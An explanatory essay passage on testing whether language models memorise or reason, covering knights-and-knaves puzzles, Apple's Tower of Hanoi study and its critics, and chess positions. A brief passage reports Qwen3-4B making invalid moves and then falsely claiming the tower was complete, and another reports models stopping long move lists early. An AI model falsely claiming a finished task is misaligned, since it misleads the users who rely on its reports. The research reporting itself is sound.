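Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, ran such an experiment with knights and knaves. Their program generates puzzles with two to eight islanders. It gives each islander a random statement, built from simple claims such as "Bob is a knave" and connectives such as "and", "not" and "if and only if". It then tries every combination of knights and knaves, and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination makes every knight's statement true and every knave's statement false. With eight islanders there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles, so a newly generated one is almost certainly new to any model.

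The program can also change a puzzle slightly and work out the new answer. It replaces one islander's statement, or one claim inside a statement, and checks that the solution has changed. Other changes affect only the presentation, such as giving the islanders unusual names or reordering their statements.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two models on these puzzles, which means that they trained finished models further on new material. Meta's Llama3-8B went through its training puzzles 50 times and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini five times. There were 200 training puzzles with two islanders and 1,000 for each other number of islanders. Some versions of the models trained only on puzzles and answers, while others also trained on worked steps. The researchers controlled only part of the training data, because both models had already trained on a vast amount of other text, which probably included some knights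 and knaves puzzles.

### The memorisation score

A student who has learned the answers by heart does well on the practice questions and badly once they change a little. Xie and colleagues turned this idea into a score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and 54 of those 90 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency is 54/90, or 0.6, so its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. The score is therefore the share of all the puzzles, here 36 of 100, that the model solved in their original form but not after the change.

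A model can get a score above zero without recalling anything. If it uses a known method and makes random errors on one puzzle in ten, it will solve 90 of the originals and about 81 of the 90 changed versions, for a score of 0.09. The table shows other invented cases.

| Model (invented) | Solved out of 100 | Still solved after the change | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls answers and can do nothing else | 90 | 0 | 0.90 |
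| Recalls answers and can also work out 60% of new puzzles | 90 | 54 | 0.36 |
| Uses a method and slips on one puzzle in ten | 90 | 81 | 0.09 |
| Uses a method and slips on half | 50 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Solves almost nothing | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |

As Xie and colleagues point out, a low score is therefore a good sign only if accuracy is high. A middling score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Random slips should affect training and unseen puzzles alike, so it helps to check whether the score is higher on the training puzzles. For the fine-tuned models, it generally was.

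### Memorisation and generalisation grew together

GPT-4o mini solved close to 100% of its training puzzles with three and five islanders. On training puzzles with eight islanders, memorisation scores reached about 0.5. Changes to the logic lowered accuracy more than most changes to the presentation did. However, the models got almost nothing right after one change to the presentation, which redefined the roles so that knights always lie. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. If so, the error is a kind of recall unrelated to any particular puzzle.

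But the same training also made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally raised scores on both larger and smaller puzzles. In the most demanding test, GPT-4o mini was trained on 10,000 eight-islander puzzles with answers but no worked steps, and then solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. A random guess among the 256 possible answers would be right 0.4% of the time, so the model had learned something general about these puzzles.

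As training went on, the memorisation score rose even though the models became more consistent on the puzzles they solved. This can happen because the score also depends on accuracy. To use invented numbers again, if accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while the share of solved puzzles that fail after a change falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.21 to 0.36. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the model was getting worse at reasoning.

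Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers. In the answer to every training puzzle, they reversed the role of at least one islander, chosen at random. Llama3-8B still improved on new puzzles, and it can't have done so by recalling the training answers, which were all wrong. The researchers suggest that it learned from the islanders whose roles were still right. Some of the gain might also come from learning how to set out an answer. But GPT-4o mini, the stronger model, improved only when no more than half of the training answers were wrong.

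What the models learned remains unclear. Xie and colleagues say the models may have learned shortcuts that solve only some of the puzzles, which would explain why no model reached 100% on new ones.

### Later work on the same question

*Logic-RL*, by a different team (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), used the same kind of puzzle and the same score to compare two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate supplied solutions. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and a program rewards the good ones. Here the model earned points for a correct answer and for setting out its thinking in the required format, and lost points otherwise.

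In *Logic-RL*, reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 19% to 89%, averaged over puzzles with two to eight islanders. The training puzzles had three to seven islanders, but accuracy on puzzles with eight also rose, from 1% to 67%. The model also more than doubled its score on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rose only slightly while its memorisation score rose quickly. The paper concludes that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises, a slogan from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues.

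Later studies disagree about the slogan. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) supports it. The researchers trained copies of one model on identical data, some with reinforcement learning and others with fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning copies did well in many domains, while the fine-tuned ones sometimes lost general abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that much of the earlier evidence came from short training runs, solutions of uneven quality, or small and early models.

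The most recent study, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of the difference to the amount of data. During reinforcement learning a model produces many attempts at each problem, so it effectively trains on far more solutions than the original dataset contains. When the researchers gave the fine-tuned model as many correct solutions as the model trained by reinforcement learning had produced, it generalised much better. When they matched the total number of attempts, it generalised just as well. They found that larger sets of solutions include more of the rare methods, which help on new problems. This probably explains part of the *Logic-RL* result, though Hou and colleagues don't report repeating that experiment.

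Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found that a model can memorise its training examples to excess and keep its accuracy on ordinary test questions, but do worse on altered or unfamiliar ones. A test made of new but similar puzzles would not reveal this. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a training method that made the written steps on knights-and-knaves puzzles sounder but left answer accuracy about the same, so a model may give the right answer after faulty reasoning.

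Scores from different studies may not be comparable, even when the puzzles come from a generator. Xie, Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of eight-islander puzzles, while *Logic-RL* reports 20%. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, different prompts or different ways of extracting the answer, and any of these could affect the scores more than the ability they set out to measure.

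### A model that has seen nothing but the 15-puzzle

Full control of the training data requires training a model from scratch. Aatish Bhatia did this with the 15-puzzle in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026). The player puts fifteen numbered tiles in order on a four-by-four grid by sliding them into the one gap.

Bhatia invented a language of 17 tokens: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the gap and a full stop. A "sentence" begins with 16 tokens that list the starting board. Each token after that names the next tile to move, and the full stop marks the end. For example, if only tile 15 is out of place, the sentence lists 1 to 14, the gap and 15, followed by the move "15" and the full stop. An ordinary solving program, which Bhatia calls the teacher, solved a million random boards, and a GPT-type model trained only on the resulting sentences, with no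 English text or other puzzles.

The trained model solved 99.9% of random boards. Of 3,000 test boards, it played exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996, solved two in a different way and failed on two. The model can't have done this by recalling whole solutions, because the test boards were not in the training set. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards, and the model was trained on about one in ten million of them.

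Then Bhatia gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. The model made several moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the correct response was only a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so it was not close to choosing correctly.

The model was close to perfect on well-scrambled boards, which were plentiful in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on easier boards. Bhatia attributes this to the fact that random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards probably contained none.

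Every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from the end, so the model was trained on the final move about a million times. But that board came after a long series of moves, and practically never as a starting position. What the model learned about finishing a puzzle seems to have depended on the moves that came before. It learned the teacher's method well enough to apply it to trillions of boards, but it did not learn the method's aim, which is to put the tiles in order and stop.

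When a model solves a hard puzzle and fails an easier version, as with the altered riddles in the previous section, it has not necessarily stored the answer to the hard one. Bhatia's model failed in just this way and had no stored answers to the boards it solved. A method the model has learned can also fail on easy cases if they look unlike anything in the training data. Similarly, after training on worked solutions to eight-islander knights and knaves puzzles, GPT-4o mini sometimes got stuck on two-islander ones and listed the same assumptions over and over.

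ChatGPT and Claude may not have the same blind spot. Those models train on far more varied text, and also by trial and error, whereas Bhatia's only imitated one teacher. Adding a few thousand easy boards to the training data might well fix this fault. For a commercial model, though, nobody outside the company knows which cases are similarly rare in the training data, so a tester may find such a gap only by accident.

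### Looking for recall and reasoning inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine what happens between the question and the answer. As a model processes a token, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. Directions in that space often correspond to particular properties. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares each direction to a slider that parts of the model can move. In an idealised account of recall, one part of the model carries the "Michael" setting to the token "Jordan", and the two together move the slider for "basketball".

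Xie, Huang and colleagues looked for such traces in their fine-tuned Llama models. They recorded the internal state for 200 true and 200 false statements about each kind of puzzle, then fitted a simple classifier to tell them apart. It did so almost perfectly around the 14th or 15th layer, and it needed later layers for puzzles with more islanders, as expected if the model was computing something. However, they tested the classifier on the same statements they had fitted it to. With thousands of numbers per layer and only 400 statements, a classifier can often separate the two groups even if the difference is meaningless. The better evidence is that the same procedure worked much less well on the model before fine-tuning.

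They also tried to predict which of the solved training puzzles the model would still solve after a change. Given a random pair, one that the model still solved and one that it didn't, a classifier using the model's internal state ranked the two correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier using only the text of the puzzle and the answer did so 63% of the time. The internal state carries some information about the difference, but too little to determine how the model solved any single puzzle.

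*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identifies the direction mentioned in the opening section, which separates questions that call for reasoning from those that call for recall. The researchers averaged a model's internal state over each group of questions and subtracted one average from the other. The result held in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, across several subjects and languages. Coding problems, which need both abilities, fell near the boundary between the two groups.

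The researchers then pushed the internal state along this direction while the model answered. On reasoning questions from a broad exam, pushing towards reasoning raised Gemma2-9B's score from 29% to 45%, but Mistral-7B's only from 20.8% to 21.7%. Pushing the other way lowered scores on GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, less than on copies of those problems with new numbers. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly answering from memory.

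That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. GPT-4o had sorted many of the questions into the two groups, so the direction partly reflects what another model classified as reasoning. The study also covers mostly short answers and leaves open whether the direction would matter when a model writes out a long chain of steps.

### Removing memorised text from the weights

Merullo and colleagues go further in their study of loss curvature, because they change the weights and measure what the model can no longer do. Loss is the model's prediction error, and curvature describes how quickly that error grows when a weight is changed slightly. The curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose that slightly changing one component adds 1,000 units of error on a single memorised passage and none on 99,999 other texts. The average increase is 0.01. A component that adds one unit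 on every text has an average increase of 1, a hundred times as large. Ranking components by average curvature therefore puts those used across many texts above those that serve one passage.

The method has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix to be edited, record the signals going in and the error signals coming back.
2. Find the recurring patterns in both and use them to split the matrix into components, each of which links an input pattern to an output pattern.
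3. Estimate each component's average curvature by multiplying the strengths of its two patterns.
4. Keep the highest-ranked components until they account for 60% of the total curvature, set the others to zero and test the model again.

To check that this edit removes memorised material, Merullo and colleagues tested it on an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. A model can reproduce such labels only by memorising them. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 82% of these images. Afterwards it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 67%, although it had never been shown the true labels for these images.

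In the larger OLMo model, the edit cut word-for-word completion of memorised passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Completion of famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the method, fell to 16%. The edited model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its performance on logic puzzles barely changed, but its arithmetic and factual recall got worse. It could still name most countries' largest cities, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Facts that come up often in training seem to depend on more widely shared components than rare facts do.

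As with arithmetic, it is still unclear whether the low-ranked components in general hold memorised fragments or specialised mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the memorised text is gone, since removed material tends to reappear after further training. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, found that a different curvature measure can show when a model as a whole has begun to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image were in the training data. A tester who wants to know whether one famous riddle was in the training set would need that kind of information about individual items.

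Merullo and colleagues edited language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and a larger model might compute sums that a small one has to memorise. Outsiders can't repeat the procedure on a leading commercial model, because they would need its weights, and to check the result they would need passages known to be in its training data. A model in reasoning mode may write thousands of tokens before answering. It may recall a fact in one line, apply a standard method in the next and combine them in a way that no training text did, so even a reliable measure of recall for each token would not show whether the argument as a whole was new.

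## Apple's Tower of Hanoi study and the replies to it

Besides altering or disguising a puzzle, a tester can make it bigger, so that an answer stored for one size no longer fits but a general method should still work. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning models of early 2025 on four puzzles of adjustable size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size.

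Apple researchers concluded in a June 2025 study that the models had fundamental limitations. The study soon reached the general press. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, asked in a headline whether it was "a knockout blow for LLMs". Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the study got far more attention than it deserved. Other critics found faults in the test, including unsolvable puzzles.

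### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks ordered by size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

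The full solution is very long, but each step is easy because a simple rule gives the disk to move. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, gives the disk's rank from smallest to largest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered move.

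The other three puzzles were:

- Checker jumping. A row has n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and a gap between them. The two colours must swap sides by sliding forward into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River crossing. A number of actors and their agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two or three people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
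- Blocks World. The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order and may move only the top block of a stack.

The study mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its non-reasoning model V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, but could not run code. A program then played through the model's list of moves. It accepted solutions longer than necessary but failed any attempt that contained an illegal move.

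### The collapse in accuracy

On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning mode matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. For the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The reasoning models wrote longer thinking as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, their thinking became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. On easy puzzles, models often found the answer early and then kept thinking. In one example with two disks, Claude found the three-move solution and then went over it repeatedly, partly because it had flagged a possible misprint in the description of the goal.

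Shojaee and colleagues also put the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. This surprised the researchers, who had expected finding a method to take much more computation than following one.

Apple's researchers concluded that "these models fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". They suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that their puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

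### How small errors add up

A model can have the right method for solving the Tower of Hanoi and still make a mistake in a long solution. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, it gets all m moves right with probability pᵐ. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, criticize the Apple study for not comparing its results with this simple calculation. The table shows how often a model would solve the whole puzzle at three levels of accuracy per move.

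| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 0% | 0.03% | 44% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | about 0% | 4% |

The calculation assumes that every move has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one.

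Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to perfect on five disks, so its error rate there can't have been much above 0.2% per move, which would give a 94% success rate. At that rate, its first error on ten disks would typically come at around move 300, but it often came at around move 100. The model was apparently more likely to make an error on a larger tower, even in the early moves.

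Some errors could come from the randomness with which a model picks its tokens. Shojaee and colleagues removed this randomness for R1 by setting its temperature to zero, so that it always picked the most probable token. R1 then failed at eight disks. With randomness, it had solved the eight-disk tower in 18% of attempts and failed at nine or more. They conclude that random picks don't cause the collapse. That seems right, but the test doesn't rule out errors in which the model gives the highest probability to a wrong move. Without randomness, repeated attempts at the same tower also give practically the same answer, so each size amounts to a single attempt.

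*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers an explanation for the sudden drop. At each step of a task like this, a model should use only a few of the earlier tokens. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that it makes small errors in doing this, that the errors build up as the text gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. The errors are correlated, so accuracy doesn't follow pᵐ, as it would if the model had an independent probability p of getting each of m steps right.

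Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects how noisy each step is, and q, the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. Suppose a model gets 100 moves right 99% of the time. The formula then gives 68% for 200 moves, 25% for 400 and less than 5% for 1,000. With independent errors at a constant rate, the figures would be 98%, 96% and 90%. Accuracy can therefore collapse over a fairly short range even if the model works in the same way throughout.

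To test the formula, Raju and Netrapalli asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disk tower. They labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help, and put the binary rule in the prompt. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 still collapsed as c grew, and the formula fitted the results. They take this as evidence that small random errors, rather than a failure of reasoning, cause the collapse.

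A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, though it worked once the prompt forced the model to use a particular procedure. The experiment does show that a model can fail on a long list of moves even when the prompt tells it how to choose each one, as in Apple's own test.

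### A joke taken for a refutation

The best-known reply to Apple is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen ran the experiments and had Claude Opus do most of the writing. According to the news site The Decoder, he meant it as a joke and it was full of errors, but it went viral and many people took it for a serious rebuttal. He called the experience "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying he understood the reaction after a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about the same quality, so his satire looked like a real paper.

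One of the errors, in an earlier version of the reply, was to assume that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a limit of 64,000 tokens would stop a model at six or seven disks. This seemed to explain Apple's result, because accuracy began to collapse close to that point. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers pointed out that models don't repeat the list at every step. He notes that a human commenter, not Claude, had suggested the assumption.

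The reply also made some valid points, and other critics took up several of them.

### Output limits and unfinished lists

In the corrected version, Lawsen counts about ten tokens per move. At that rate, the list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the token limit, but the list for 13 takes about 82,000 and doesn't. Khan and colleagues estimate eight tokens per move and also put the cutoff at about 13 disks. Beyond that point, no model could have passed Apple's test, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the results for more than 12 disks.

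Token limits can't explain the failures at eight disks, because the full list of 255 moves takes fewer than 3,000 tokens. Apple's researchers also point out that the first wrong move at that size typically came after only 40 or 50 moves.

A model may also stop early to avoid writing out a very long list. Lawsen quotes a response that a Twitter user got when repeating the test: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI models, gives a similar explanation for the shorter thinking near the collapse. According to The Decoder, he thinks the models recognised their limitations and looked for an alternative to writing out thousands of moves by hand, which he calls "evidence of good judgment". *Lost in Context* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi to study a related behaviour it calls "context anxiety".

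The position of the errors is the best answer to this objection too, but it isn't conclusive. A model that simply stops leaves an incomplete list of correct moves, whereas Apple's program found wrong moves early in the list. However, a model that has decided not to work through the puzzle may still write some moves to satisfy the request, and those could go wrong early. The position of the first error doesn't distinguish this from a mistake made while trying to solve the puzzle.

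A single attempt can include both an invalid move and a false claim of completion. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves with a tower of seven disks. On move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3, although the smallest disk should move on every odd-numbered move. It continued with invalid moves and ended at move 63 with the claim that all the disks had arrived, although seven disks take at least 127 moves.

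### River crossings that nobody can solve

Apple's original test included river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. Lawsen, citing a 2018 paper by Efimova, pointed out that these puzzles have no solution, so every answer counted as a failure.

Six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The far bank can then hold at most three pairs, which happens when three agents cross to join their actors. To bring the boat back, either all three agents return, which undoes the progress, or one complete pair does, since anyone else would leave an actor with the wrong agents. Once a pair has returned, leaving two on the far bank, the boat can either take one pair across, which only restores the previous position, or take all the remaining agents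 at once. That works with five pairs, because only three agents remain, but with six pairs there are four, too many for the boat.

Lawsen says Apple's test gave models zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle was impossible. But a model that says "impossible" may not have worked this out. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini solvable river-crossing puzzles, including one with five pairs and a boat for three, without letting it run code. It failed to solve them and in some cases declared them "logically impossible". An unsolvable puzzle can be a useful test only if the tester knows it is unsolvable and includes similar solvable ones.

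In the revised version of their study, Shojaee and colleagues keep only river-crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They describe the change mildly, saying that larger puzzles need a boat for four and are less suitable for testing planning. Their main answer is that most models had already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 boat trips. This is a good answer because neither an output limit nor an impossible puzzle can explain that failure.

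Lawsen found a smaller fault in the Blocks World test. The prompt he quotes asked for the minimum sequence of moves, but the grading accepted any legal solution. A minimum sequence can be much harder to find than one that merely works, so a model that followed the instructions could waste effort on a requirement that didn't affect its score. The revised study prints the request without the word "minimum".

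### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens. Listing every move would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. However, he says he ran too few trials for a firm result.

Chan likewise thinks a model that can explain the method and write a working program has a functional understanding of the puzzle. He argues that people also rely on learned shortcuts, as when they catch a ball without solving any equations. He also asks why anyone should judge the model alone when products such as ChatGPT can run code. Willison quotes Marcus as saying he is not interested in an artificial general intelligence "that can't do arithmetic".

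Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compare letting a model answer with a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the subject.

This reply weakens the claim that the program demonstrates reasoning, since the model may have recalled the whole program. But it also weakens Apple's conclusion, because if the models had the method in their weights, their failure to write out 1,023 moves doesn't show that they lacked a general solution.

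Letting a model run code can reveal more when it doesn't have a ready-made solution. Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o and o4-mini use Python on a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Both began with a faulty plan. GPT-4o carried out its plan and presented an invalid solution, while o4-mini simulated its plan, detected the failure, and switched to a plan that worked. This was a single comparison of two models, but it's better evidence of reasoning than a program for the Tower of Hanoi, because o4-mini changed its method in response to a failed test.

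### The July 2025 replication

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long answers caused the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request gave the position of the disks after the previous moves. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

They also had two copies of the model take turns. This worked worse, and the copies had problems starting at four disks. They rarely broke the rules, but they often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

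Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output limits were only part of the explanation. The results support this, but there were only ten trials per size, and a model that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten 11% of the time. Working in batches also changes the task. A model that writes one continuous list can follow the recursive plan from the beginning, while a model that receives a half-finished tower has to work out which part of the plan comes next. The paired copies' endless legal moves look more like losing track of the plan than making mistakes in carrying it out.

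The same model, Gemini, did far better on river crossings than Apple's results would suggest. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable crossings, and Gemini solved even the one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. That puzzle is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 one-way trips. Gemini had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat that holds three, where no such simple pattern works.

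The length of the answer can't fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Gemini completed nearly 200 crossings in one answer, but failed on a tower that takes 255 moves even when it could write the moves a few at a time.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no reasoning mode, and prompted the model for only one move at a time. Each request contained a strategy for the puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with its move and the new position.

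The harness asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes selects the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the model is wrong once in a thousand replies, taking one reply per move would almost certainly lead to an error somewhere in a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes cuts the chance of an error to about one in a million per move, so the whole solution succeeds about 35% of the time. A lead of three cuts it to about one in a billion, which raises the success rate to 99.9%.

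This calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues found some moves on which the model repeatedly made errors, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such errors, the harness threw away replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, whereas in Apple's study errors seem to have become more frequent. The most likely reason is that each request in the new system was short, so the model never had to process a growing list of earlier moves. This fits Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, although voting and the supplied strategy also helped the system as a whole.

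Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing whether models can execute clear instructions, not whether models can work out how to solve a problem. Their result shows that the collapse Apple reported is not a limit on systems built from language models, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could solve the same tower by itself.

Evidence about newer models is sparse. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle. It reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the disks. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer still, and nobody seems to have published results for them on Apple's four puzzles.

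### What the puzzles measured

The Tower of Hanoi test mainly measured whether a model could carry out a known method without a mistake. The models could write a program to solve the puzzle, and the strategy that Meyerson and colleagues supplied is the one that models most often suggest. Supplying a method in Apple's test probably made no difference because the models already had one. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues describe the problem as a limitation in "the execution of logical steps". They disagree with the critics largely about whether such a failure counts as a failure of reasoning. The study had no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would do better at writing out hundreds of moves correctly.

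The small river-crossing puzzles come closer to testing whether a model can find a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but it failed on the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, usually by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of river crossings with more than two pairs. If so, Claude had a known method for the tower but had to work out the river crossing itself.

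Claude sometimes misapplied the puzzle's rules, a more basic problem than failing to find a plan. In one attempt with two pairs, it rejected several legal positions as violations of the rule about agents, then accepted a solution that broke that rule. The prompt included a valid solution for two pairs as an example of the required format. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with crossings in a two-person boat, so the weakness was limited to particular models.

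The checker jumping results are harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues supplied a method for this puzzle too, and again it didn't help. They take this as evidence that the models have a general problem with execution. But the method is only to try possible moves and go back at dead ends, so the model still has to search for the solution. It could fail in the search, in keeping track of the board, or in both.

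## Games whose solutions are published: chess, Baba Is You and TIS-100

Rules, strategy guides, records of past play and complete walkthroughs for popular games are easy to find online, as are programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi. When a language model plays such a game well, it may be recalling a published move, applying a method from a guide, or reasoning about the position. A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by inventing a game, as one person did with the puzzle game Starburst. But a new game lacks well-known positions to compare with fresh ones and long-standing records to beat, both of which are useful for testing.

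When testers use existing games, models may remember the published solutions. Testers have dealt with this in four ways. They generate new positions, keep the game secret, search the models' transcripts for remembered solutions, or look for results better than anything published. Models with web access can also look up solutions, which is a separate problem.

### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

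Large databases of chess games show which positions people have actually played. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used one to estimate how familiar a position is to a language model, without seeing the model's training data. They made three groups of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players. They all come from well-studied openings.
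- Near positions arise when a program plays ten random legal moves for each side from the start. None of them is in the database, but the pieces and pawns still stand roughly as they do in normal games.
- Unfamiliar positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most of them could hardly occur in a real game.

The models received each position as a line of text in a standard notation and had to name the best move. The chess engine Stockfish measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 centipawns and assigned that maximum to every illegal move. They tested the GPT models in autumn 2025 and the other two in March 2026.

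| Model | Illegal moves: familiar | Near | Unfamiliar | Average loss: familiar | Near | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 82% | 96% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 28% | 68% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3% | 21% | 65% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2% | 17% | 72% | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8% | 52% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
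| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12% | 9 | 70 | 287 |

(The GPT rows use moves written as a pair of squares and the others use standard chess notation, so small differences between rows mean little.)

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. In familiar positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter of a pawn per legal move, while a random legal move would lose roughly four times as much. In unfamiliar positions, its legal moves were no better than random ones.

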